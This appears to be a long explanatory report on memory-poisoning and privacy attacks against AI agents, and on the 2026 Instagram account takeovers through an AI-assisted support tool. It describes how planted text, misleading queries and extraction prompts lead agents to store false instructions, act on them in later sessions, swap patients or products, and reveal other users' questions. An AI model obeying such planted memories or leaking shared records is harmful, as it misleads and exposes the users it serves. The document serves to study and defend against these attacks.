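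Whether an agent retrieves a memory depends mainly on what the later task is about. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a separate program choosing which memories to retrieve. In ordinary conversations on a related subject, the program retrieved the planted memory 90% to 95% of the time, and the models' answers then reflected it in 42% to 85% of cases. In conversations about something else, it retrieved the memory only 3% to 8% of the time, and even when a model had the memory in context, it affected at most 6% of conversations. A false note about someone's diet is therefore unlikely to affect a conversation about her tax return. Assistants that load every memory into every conversation, as ChatGPT did when Rehberger tested it, skip the retrieval stage.

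### MPBench's four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory:

- **An explicit instruction.** The agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores it as given.
- **A standing rule.** The agent's system prompt tells it to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **A summary.** When a conversation ends or grows too long, the agent condenses it and stores the result.
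- **A procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps so that it can repeat them.

A user's correction can trigger the fourth route. If a user tells an agent that it filed her invoices in the wrong folder, the agent may save a revised procedure for filing invoices. That procedure may include everything the agent did in the task, including any step that came from a stranger's document. A false procedure can do more direct damage than a false fact, because the agent carries it out.

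The attacker in MPBench is always an outsider, so he can't make such a correction. The benchmark therefore tests whether an outsider's text can get into a saved procedure, but not what happens when the correction itself is a lie.

### Results on OpenClaw and Hermes

The two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, are open-source, and both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent performed a task that involved the malicious text. Another language model, acting as judge, then searched the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the researchers asked the agent a related question and checked whether its answer or action reflected the instruction.

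The benchmark's attack success rate, the share of cases in which the planted instruction ended up in memory, averaged 50.46%. Its retrieval success rate (RSR), the share of stored instructions that changed the agent's behaviour in the later session, averaged 41.05%. RSR leaves out cases in which the agent stored nothing harmful, so it does not mean that 41% of all attacks changed what an agent did.

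The share of attacks that passed both tests can be calculated from the published results by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products:

| Agent | Attack success rate (stored) | RSR (changed behaviour, if stored) | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |
| Average of the two | 50.46% | 41.05% | about 24% |

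An attack on Hermes was about eight times as likely to change the agent's later behaviour as an attack on OpenClaw, so the averages describe neither agent well.

Dash and colleagues attribute this to how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and it condenses its memory when the contents reach 2,200 characters, or a few paragraphs. It also loads its memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. It also doesn't write procedures from experience, so only Hermes was exposed to the fourth route of attack.

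The explanation is plausible, but the gap between the agents does not appear in other tests. Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw and Hermes, using three other models. When the agents used their built-in memory, the whole attack succeeded in about 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on Hermes. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. On both agents, success rates were much lower with MiniMax-M3 than with GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different attacks, but the MPBench result may not hold for other models.

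### The design flaws behind the results

Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine flaws, two of them in the models. The models confuse instructions with data, which makes prompt injection possible, and they lose track of which source supplied what when they read text from several sources at once.

The prompts have two more flaws. A rule to save "relevant or important" information doesn't define those terms, and a false statement about the user's preferences can easily seem relevant. Prompts for writing summaries usually don't tell the model to treat a stranger's text differently from the user's own words.

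The other five are in the software around the model. Typically, once the model decides to store an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored, and nothing checks a new procedure before the agent saves it. The user's messages share one context with everything the agent reads, and outside text can influence when the agent writes a summary. Finally, Hermes refines its saved procedures as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed. A harmful step that works as the attacker intended produces no error, so each use makes it look more reliable.

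### MemoryDojo's task sequences and two measures

MPBench examines one later session, whereas *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines many. It contains 155 sequences of tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. A typical task is to create a calendar event or compare car rentals. Of the sequences, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences after filling the agent's memory with about 48 earlier conversations.

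The researchers normally add malicious text once, to something the agent reads in its first task. Each later task runs in a separate session with a fresh context, so the text can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker has a different aim in each domain, such as getting the agent to send a particular payment.

The benchmark measures behaviour in two ways, here called run-level and task-level reach. A run is one pass through a sequence, and a later task is any task after the one in which the agent read the malicious text.

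```
run-level reach  = runs in which at least one later task met the attacker's aim
                   ÷ all runs

task-level reach = later tasks that met the attacker's aim
                   ÷ all later tasks in all runs
```

Suppose there are two runs with five later tasks each. In the first run, the agent does what the attacker wanted in two tasks, and in the second run it never does. Run-level reach is 1/2, or 50%, and task-level reach is 2/10, or 20%. If the two affected tasks had been in different runs, task-level reach would still be 20%, but run-level reach would be 100%.

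Run-level reach better indicates how many users would suffer some harm, while task-level reach better indicates how often harm would happen. Task-level reach gives more weight to long runs because they contain more tasks. Unlike MPBench's RSR, both measures include the runs in which the agent never stored the text.

### Results by memory system

Yang and colleagues connected the same agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to five open-source memory systems. These are the results for sequences within one domain:

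| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Run-level reach | Task-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 99% | 90% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98% | 86% | 39% | 20% |
| Letta | A core summary, past conversations and an archive | 99% | 65% | 17% | 15% |
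| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 98% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 15% | 8% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the malicious text or some version of it. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because its extraction step discarded some of it. The systems differed more in retrieval. A-MEM returns notes that can contain much of the original session, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the session that contained the malicious text. Graphiti also stored the text, but its searches return short statements about relations, which often left the text out.

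Even after retrieving the text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of tasks with four of the systems, and in 14% with Mem0. Many attacks failed at this last stage, as they did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Letta's two figures are unusually close together. The attack reached few runs, but in those runs it seems to have affected most of the later tasks. Letta keeps its core summary in context during every task, so a planted instruction in that summary is present each time.

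With A-MEM, run-level reach was also much higher than the 25% of runs in which the agent obeyed the malicious text on first reading it. In at least a fifth of runs, therefore, the agent ignored the text at first and acted on it later. A user who saw the agent handle a suspicious document correctly could not assume that the document had done no harm.

Attacks tuned to each memory system did better on all five, raising task-level reach by between about 2 and 31 percentage points.

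### Mixed tasks and fuller memories

The sequences that mix domains are closer to how people use a general assistant. In these, planted text mostly affected tasks in the domain the attacker targeted. With Letta, the agent met the attacker's aim in 38% of later tasks in that domain and 6% of tasks in other domains. With Graphiti, the figures were 11% and 0%. These results fit Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that planted memories have most effect on related subjects. They also suggest that MPBench's RSR is too high an estimate for an ordinary later session, because MPBench's follow-up question always concerned a related subject.

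Filling the memory with earlier conversations reduced the effect further:

| Memory system | Task-level reach, memory empty at the start | Task-level reach, after about 48 conversations | Run-level reach, after about 48 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 22% |

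These figures are safest to compare only with one another, since Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the mixed sequences used the plain or the tuned attacks. They attribute the decline to competition, because a search through a full memory has more genuine entries to return. With Letta, the existing memories may also have kept the planted text out of the core summary. If this holds for commercial assistants, a new user's nearly empty memory, like the one in Rehberger's test of Claude, would be easier to poison than one built up over months.

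The other four systems were still unsafe despite competition. With Memora, the attacker succeeded in only about one task in 19, but at least once in nearly half the runs.

The planted text also spread: agents in all five systems sometimes wrote it into new memories after retrieving it. In the single-domain tests, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry would have left the copies in place.

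Asking the agent to clean up its own memory also has drawbacks. When Chen and colleagues tried this after successful attacks, agents removed or neutralised the planted memory in 86.3% of cases on average. They did this while keeping all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of cases. In most failures, the agent removed the false memory but also lost something true.

### The effect on ordinary usefulness

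Poisoning an agent's memory made little difference to whether it completed users' tasks. Yang and colleagues tested this in the mixed sequences with a filled memory, where poisoned agents still completed between 70% and 83% of tasks, depending on the memory system. Someone who judged an assistant by whether it completed tasks would therefore have had no reason to suspect an attack.

The researchers also ended each of these runs with a question about the earlier conversations, to test whether the agent still remembered them. Agents using A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 answered less accurately after an attack than without one. The difference was not significant for Letta and Memora. Planted text can therefore make genuine memories harder to use, even when the agent never carries out the attacker's instruction.

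### What the benchmarks can and cannot show

The two benchmarks use the same abbreviations for different things. In MemoryDojo, the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the planted text in the same session. RSR is the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved the text, whether or not it acted on the text. Memora's RSR of 86% therefore can't be compared with Hermes's 65%. Lin and colleagues warn that published success rates in this field generally aren't comparable, because studies use different procedures and count different cases.

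Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable than comparisons between benchmarks, but each result still applies only to a particular combination of agent, memory system and model. Chen and colleagues found that replacing OpenClaw's built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attacks' success rate with all three models. In Hermes with MiniMax-M3, the same change raised the success rate from 35% to 49%. Developers therefore can't make an agent safe just by choosing the memory system with the lowest attack success rate.

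Both benchmarks use open-source software, which lets researchers inspect every stored entry, but most people use closed products that don't allow this. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their main tests, so the result shows that such attacks also work on real products, but not how often a typical attack would work.

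The tasks are also artificial. Dash and colleagues had a language model write their test cases from templates. For email, Slack and web pages, they gave the agent the malicious text in a block marked as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text itself. The marking may have made the agents more careful than they would be in normal use. MemoryDojo's agents fetch their own material, but its sequences reuse only 97 tasks. In both benchmarks, every test starts with an agent about to read malicious text, so the rates don't measure how often this happens to real users.

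Language models also did much of the judging. Dash and colleagues say that a manual check of a random sample confirmed their judge's decisions, but they give no figure. Chen and colleagues had two people label the same 500 records, and their judge agreed with one 90.6% of the time and with the other 91.8%. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two systems may not be real. MemoryDojo's reach figures are more reliable in three of the four domains, where they are based on whether the agent sent a particular message or payment.

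The most important gap for correction channels is that neither MPBench nor MemoryDojo covers attackers who are themselves users. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included users' own messages as one of three routes into memory. Across the three routes, ten models gave the attacker's intended answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Some of Chen and colleagues' cases also begin with an ordinary message to the agent. People who lie to their own assistant mostly mislead themselves, so the gap matters most for agents whose memory several people share.

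## Agents that share one memory among many users

A hospital could give all its clinicians the same AI agent for searching patients' records. EHRAgent, a research system built for this, turns a plain-English question into a program that searches the hospital's database. It stores each question with the program it wrote. When a new question arrives, it shows the model the four most similar stored questions and their programs as examples to imitate. The agent can therefore improve with use without anyone retraining the model.

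An agent that imitates records of past questions works better when everyone's questions go into the same memory. A doctor on her first day has no past questions, but her colleagues have probably asked something similar. Sharing also lets one user affect or observe another. The agent may imitate another user's misleading record when it answers the doctor. When it answers that user, it puts other people's questions into the model's context, and the user may be able to get the model to repeat them.

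Such an agent can store any request as an example for later ones, so users can change its answers just by using it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that store a request only if the user was satisfied with the result. This gives little protection against attackers, who judge the results of their own requests. In the paper's tests, EHRAgent stored everything, because its users often can't tell whether an answer is right.

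The large consumer assistants keep each user's memory separate. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting concerns training and does not let one user's assistant access another user's memories. The risk mainly concerns agents that organisations set up for groups.

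### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary queries

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker can't edit the shared memory directly or change other users' queries, but his own queries lead the agent to save misleading records there. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves those records and looks up patient B instead.

The researchers tested EHRAgent on two hospital databases, a shopping agent called RAP on a simulated store, and a simple agent that answered exam questions. For each setup, they chose nine targets, such as patients or products, and sent 10 or 15 attack queries per target. The injection success rate is the share of those queries for which the agent produced the misleading reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of later questions about the target for which the agent followed that reasoning.

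| Agent and model | What the attacker wanted | Injection success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III database (GPT-4) | Another patient's data | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU database (GPT-4) | A different medicine | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP (GPT-4) | A different product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP (GPT-4o) | A different product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

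On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. On questions unrelated to the target, the medical and shopping agents did about as well as before, but the exam agent's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

These rates depend on what the memory already held. EHRAgent started with four harmless records and the other two agents with none. The researchers mixed 30 or 50 ordinary queries in with the attack, but none of these mentioned the target, so the agent had no harmless record about patient A to imitate. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and above 95% with the shopping agent.

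Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent that already had six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient:

| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six correct records, 3 retrieved | Six correct records, 5 retrieved | Six correct records, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | about 7% | 20% | 38% |
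| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Retrieving more records made the attack on the medical agent more successful, because genuine records about the patient ranked first and a wider search also brought in the planted ones. Zou and colleagues found the opposite with a poisoned document store, where the planted passages ranked first.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital's system would hold millions of records and be much harder to poison. But the two records about the patient in their test probably did most to protect her, and a new patient would have none. The test also covered only one pair of patients and two fairly weak models.

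Gao and colleagues found that MINJA works less well on memory systems that select and summarise what they store. The attack relies on a chain of reasoning that a summary may not preserve.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that MINJA's attacker is unrealistic because he would need the victim's login details to use her agent. The objection is fair for a personal assistant, but colleagues who share an agent each have their own login, so an attacker does not need the victim's. He is, however, usually an insider whom the organisation could identify.

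### Honest clarifications can mislead other users

A user can do similar damage by accident. Suppose a clinician asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers two. A colleague who means the calendar year then asks the same question without explaining. The right answer for him is zero, but the agent reuses her definition and answers two.

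*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 such clarifications on EHRAgent and on an assistant for a Slack workspace, both running on GPT-4o. The clarifications changed other users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers wrote them by hand so that reusing them would cause errors, and paired them with related questions that the agent had previously answered correctly. The figures therefore measure how often an agent misapplies a clarification when it has the chance, not how often this happens in everyday use.

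The researchers then had a language model remove personal definitions and preferences from each record before the agent stored it. In the Slack workspace, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. It worked less well on EHRAgent, where the rate fell from 71% to 33% on one database and from 60% to 41% on the other. The model removed the clinician's explanation from the text, but the stored program still counted the past 12 months.

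In the eICU tests without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that a user would have had little reason to doubt. The agent gave no answer in the other 2%.

### Recovering other people's questions

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could read what others had asked. The researchers stored 200 past questions, drawn from research datasets, in the memory of each of two agents, EHRAgent and RAP, and ran both on GPT-4o. A language model wrote 30 prompts to make each agent reveal the examples it had retrieved from memory. These prompts recovered 50 of the 200 questions from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. The researchers tried each prompt up to three times, for a maximum of 90 attempts.

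The recovered text consisted of users' questions, not the agent's answers. A question can still reveal a lot, such as that a clinician was checking whether a particular patient had received a particular drug. The attacker could also ask the agent the same question and get the answer.

The number of questions recovered depended on the size of the memory and on how the agent judged similarity. EHRAgent normally uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. RAP compares meanings, using numerical representations of the text. The researchers tried both methods on both agents:

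| Agent | How it judges similarity | Recovered from 50 stored | Recovered from 200 stored | Recovered from 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| EHRAgent | Meaning | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| RAP | Edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| RAP | Meaning | 18 | 26 | 34 |

The attacker extracted more questions from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. When EHRAgent matched questions by edit distance, for example, he got 62% of a 50-question memory and 12% of a 500-question one. He also got more when the agent retrieved more examples per request, since a prompt can reveal only what the agent has just retrieved. With 50 prompts instead of 30, he recovered over 30% of a 200-question memory when the agent matched questions by edit distance and over 10% when it matched them by meaning, and the total was still rising.

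### Why a filter for false entries is not enough

Both attacks work because the agent uses one person's records to answer another, but they respond differently to changes in the memory:

| | Poisoning | Reading others' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A login, and a victim who later asks about the target | A login |
| More honest records in memory | Can weaken the attack, especially if they concern the target | Give the attacker more to find |
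| More records retrieved per request | Helped the attacker in Sunil and colleagues' test | Helps the attacker |
| A filter that removes false records | Helps if it can recognise them | Does not help, because the records are true |

Recognising false records is difficult too. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag attack queries. When its instructions described the patient swap, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of those aimed at the shopping or exam agents. When told to look for risks in general, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

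Sunil and colleagues used a model to score each new record for trustworthiness and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151. All 82 had perfect scores, but 54 were malicious.

### Giving each user a separate memory

Giving each user a separate memory would stop both attacks as long as the attacker has only his own account, but Dong and colleagues point out that he could hijack someone else's. Separate memories would also stop one user's definitions from spreading to her colleagues.

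The drawback is that each user loses everyone else's examples, which were the reason for sharing the memory. None of these studies measures that loss on its own. *PiSAs* (2026) provides the closest figures, from a test of agents that work for several users and exchange messages. Giving the agents a memory that was partly private and partly shared raised the completeness of their work by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information reached someone who shouldn't have seen it, from 15–28% to 36–50%. The comparison was with agents that had no memory, so some of the benefit may have come from the private part.

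Systems that keep users' memories apart often do so only by labeling each memory with its user. According to *Isolated but Exposed*, the memory service Mem0 stores all users' memories in one database and filters each search by user ID. That works as long as every memory has the right label and every search applies the filter.

Developers have failed both to label memories with their owner and to filter searches. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from users' notes but did not copy the owner's name to the new entries. If Alice wrote that she was meeting someone at three o'clock, the system treated that fact as general knowledge that any user's agent could retrieve. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside users, and fixed it with one line of code. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval*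 (2026) reports that a tool called AgentMemory failed a test of whether it kept users' memories separate. According to a later bug report, the tool's search function left out a filter.

### Checking access when the agent retrieves a record

Access checks let people share some records and keep others private. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with simulated users, in which checking who owned an entry blocked disclosure as effectively as keeping separate stores. The check ran either during the search or on the results before the model used them.

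In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them had helped build. Customers can divide their agents into groups with separate access. On 30 May 2026, the researchers found that an agent limited to its own group could read another group's entry if it had the entry's ID, because the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest, the fixed software blocked all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

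MemClaw's search function was less accurate. It returned entries outside the intended limits in 44% of tests and missed 14% of the entries it should have found. The researchers ran these searches with a key that covers the customer's whole account, so the 44% shows that the filter was weak but does not prove that anyone could exceed their permissions. In a separate test, none of 80 searches returned another group's entry.

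None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone using an agent's shared memory to deceive or spy on another user of a deployed product. In 2023, ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users, including names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, according to tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026). But a fault in caching software caused the exposure, not a fault in the assistant's memory, and no attacker was involved.

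Access rules are harder to enforce when they depend on who is asking and why. A patient's daughter may need to know the time of his appointment but have no right to his test results. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests this in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions. The model knows who is asking and what the rules are, and has to decide how much to reveal. The benchmark combines three measures into one score:

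```
score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U = share of legitimate questions answered properly
A = share of access tests in which the agent broke the rules
F = share of deletion tests in which it failed to forget
```

An agent that answers 90% of legitimate questions and fails 10% of each of the other two tests would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Multiplying the measures prevents an agent from making up for leaks by being helpful, or getting a good score by refusing everything.

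No system did well on all three. Giving the model the entire history with every question often produced the best score but is expensive. Systems that retrieved selected records were cheaper, but they still revealed forbidden or deleted information. An ownership filter is more reliable because the model never receives the forbidden record, but a simple filter can't separate the appointment from the test results if both are in the same note.

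### Removing identifying details

An agent could also strip names and patient numbers from records before storing them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* warns that this may make the records less useful as examples, but does not test this. For EHRAgent the loss might be small, because an example mainly shows how to write the program, and a placeholder could replace the patient number. Removing patient numbers might also hinder MINJA's patient swap, which depends on them, though not its swaps of medicines or products.

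Summarising records is a related approach. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising substantially reduced how much an attacker could extract and made the agent only slightly less personalised. Changing the number of records retrieved could not achieve the same result alone. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that summaries also weaken MINJA. But a summary that drops a condition, as in Chen and colleagues' payment example, can make mistakes like the one about "last year" more likely.

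Some records are sensitive even without a name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and stores them for the whole research group. A colleague who asks what the group is working on could then learn about her unpublished project. Because people also disagree about what is private, *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy test on individual survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. A rule that strips the same details from everyone's records would remove some that users are happy to share and leave in some that they want kept private.

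## Account recovery: the Instagram takeovers of 2026

Giving each user a separate memory protects them only while nobody else can log in as them. In the spring of 2026, impostors got into up to 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking an AI-assisted support tool for password resets. The tool sent the reset links to email addresses the impostors had supplied. Human staff have made similar mistakes on a company help desk and when answering requests for personal data.

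### Why a contact address can hand over an account

When someone forgets a password, most online services email a reset link to the address on the account. Anyone who can open that email can choose a new password. An impostor who gets the service to send the link to an address they control can therefore take over the account without guessing the password or breaking into the owner's mailbox.

Changing the email address on an account is normally a routine correction. People leave jobs and abandon old mailboxes, and a company that never updated its records would eventually lock many of them out. Services usually ask people to log in before changing the address, because password resets are sent there. People recovering an account don't have the password, and sometimes they have lost the mailbox too, so the company needs other evidence that the new address belongs to the account's owner.

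As with the bakery's account, if the company accepts an impostor's address, he gets the owner's private messages and security warnings. He can sometimes also use the account to log in to other services. Even if the company keeps the old address on record, a single reset link sent to the impostor's address can let him in.

### How the Instagram takeovers worked

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026 Meta said it was extending AI support to all accounts on both services. It also said the system could prevent takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of events, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change (announcement quoted in the Business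 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, 2026).

The fullest official description of the takeovers is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It describes a bug in High Touch Support, a tool that helped people who were locked out of Instagram. A user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to an email address. The system was supposed to reject the request if that address differed from the one on the account, but the bug caused it to send the link anyway.

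Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Some people may have known about the weakness before the breach, since The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a report that hackers were mentioning the method on Telegram in late March.

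The takeovers became public at the end of May, when attackers posted pro-Iranian messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The Obama White House account had not posted since 2017. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which are valuable. The hackers claimed that names they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

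### How many people were affected

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in that state. In the Nebraska letter, it counted 37 people there who had no 2FA, whose passwords somebody had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called the 37 an upper bound because some owners might have used the tool themselves. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the full 20,225, which is reasonable if Meta counted the same way everywhere.

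Internal documents put the broader group of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which attackers breached 20,000, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). The attackers took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed the usernames. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000 affected accounts. 2FA may have kept attackers out after they triggered a reset, which would fit Meta's letter.

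Inside an account, an attacker could have seen:

- the owner's email address, phone number and date of birth
- posts, photos and videos
- direct messages
- a history of the owner's activity
- connected accounts and linked services.

Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the attackers had looked at. Its count of users leaves out the people who had sent messages to those users, although those messages were exposed too.

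### What Meta repaired

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty process. It then made all potentially affected users pass a security check before using their accounts, and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to add the missing address check before relaunching the tool, and to look for similar faults in account recovery on its other services.

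The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. Meta's dates are probably more reliable, since it gave them to state authorities in a formal notice. The shutdown was limited to one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause it and leave all other products running.

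Meta could restore the right address and force a new login, but it could not retrieve messages that an attacker had already copied. An owner who got her account back might still have lost her username to a buyer.

### Did the hackers trick the chatbot?

Most early reports said that hackers had taken over the accounts through Meta's AI chatbot. The first, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described a video in which a hacker asked the chatbot to link a new email address to someone else's account. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) classified the attack as prompt injection. Meta disagreed, writing that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blaming "a separate code path". Its spokesperson Andy Stone also said back-end checks had failed and the AI agent was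 not the cause.

The request in the video supports Meta on one point, because it contains no hidden command or elaborate story. An owner locked out of her old mailbox might have written much the same thing, so even a very careful model could not have told the two requests apart from the words alone. The developer Willison (2026) argued in *1st June 2026* that the attack hardly counts as prompt injection. The text came from the tool's own user, not from a page or file the tool was reading.

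But the claim that the tool "functioned as intended" holds only for the conversation, not for the process behind it. Meta had let a chatbot start a password reset for someone who had not logged in, and nothing behind the chatbot stopped it from doing so for the wrong person. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The Decoder calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person without authority gets an authorized program to act for them.

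The two versions also differ in a technical detail. In the hackers' video, as Krebs on Security describes it, the chatbot linked the account to a new address and sent a one-time code there. Meta's letter describes a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account, and doesn't mention any change to the address on file. Meta has not published the code, so outsiders can't tell whether there was one fault or two. In both versions, the system failed to confirm that the new address belonged to the account's owner.

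The evidence therefore supports Meta's claim that the missing check was outside the model, but it does not support the impression that Meta's AI support worked safely. As a repair, training the chatbot to be more suspicious would be unreliable, because an impostor could still be polite and make a plausible request. A program that checks the requester's authority, and that the chatbot cannot overrule, would stop the impostor whatever he wrote.

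The Decoder repeats an unconfirmed report of a second method, used on Facebook's recovery process, that did involve manipulating the AI into departing from its normal behaviour.

### Did they get past two-factor authentication?

The Decoder reported that the attackers had bypassed 2FA "entirely", but Meta said in its letter that they could log in only if the owner had not turned 2FA on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said that their method had failed on every account with multi-factor authentication (MFA, a broader term that includes 2FA). This is fairly strong evidence for Meta's version, since hackers showing off a method have little reason to understate what it can do.

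Engadget's 10 June correction probably explains the confusion. Attackers could request password resets for accounts with 2FA but could not get into those accounts. An owner who received an unexpected reset message might reasonably have thought that her 2FA had failed.

Meta's total of 20,225 appears to include only users without 2FA, so it does not help settle whether attackers also entered accounts that had it.

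According to The Decoder's account of a security blog, some attackers also got past Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated video of the account holder. Meta does not mention this in its letter. If this happened, a company can't solve the problem of false addresses just by asking for a video selfie.

### Regulators and courts

No regulator or court appears to have published findings on the takeovers as of early December 2026. Recent announcements from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises Meta under EU privacy law, concern other cases. The commission's silence is little evidence of whether Meta broke the law, because its inquiries can take years. It opened an inquiry into Tinder in January 2020 and announced its decision in November 2026.

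No investigator with access to Meta's systems has reported yet, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's letters, leaked documents and the attackers' videos.

### A help desk run by people

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that impostors can manipulate AI support bots just as they can human support staff. Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, alleges that human support staff were manipulated this way in a 2023 attack. It sued its IT contractor Cognizant over the attack in a California court in July 2025.

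According to Clorox's complaint, a caller posing as a Clorox employee repeatedly phoned the help desk that Cognizant ran for the company's workers. Staff gave him a new password without checking who he was, and also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication. He later obtained the credentials of a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox says the attack disrupted its business and cost it about $380 million.

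Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was poor. The complaint gives only Clorox's version, though it quotes from transcripts of the calls.

MFA protected Instagram users because the faulty tool could reset a password but, as far as is known, could not remove the second factor. Clorox says its help desk reset both the password and the second factor. MFA's protection therefore depends on how carefully a company replaces a lost phone or security key.

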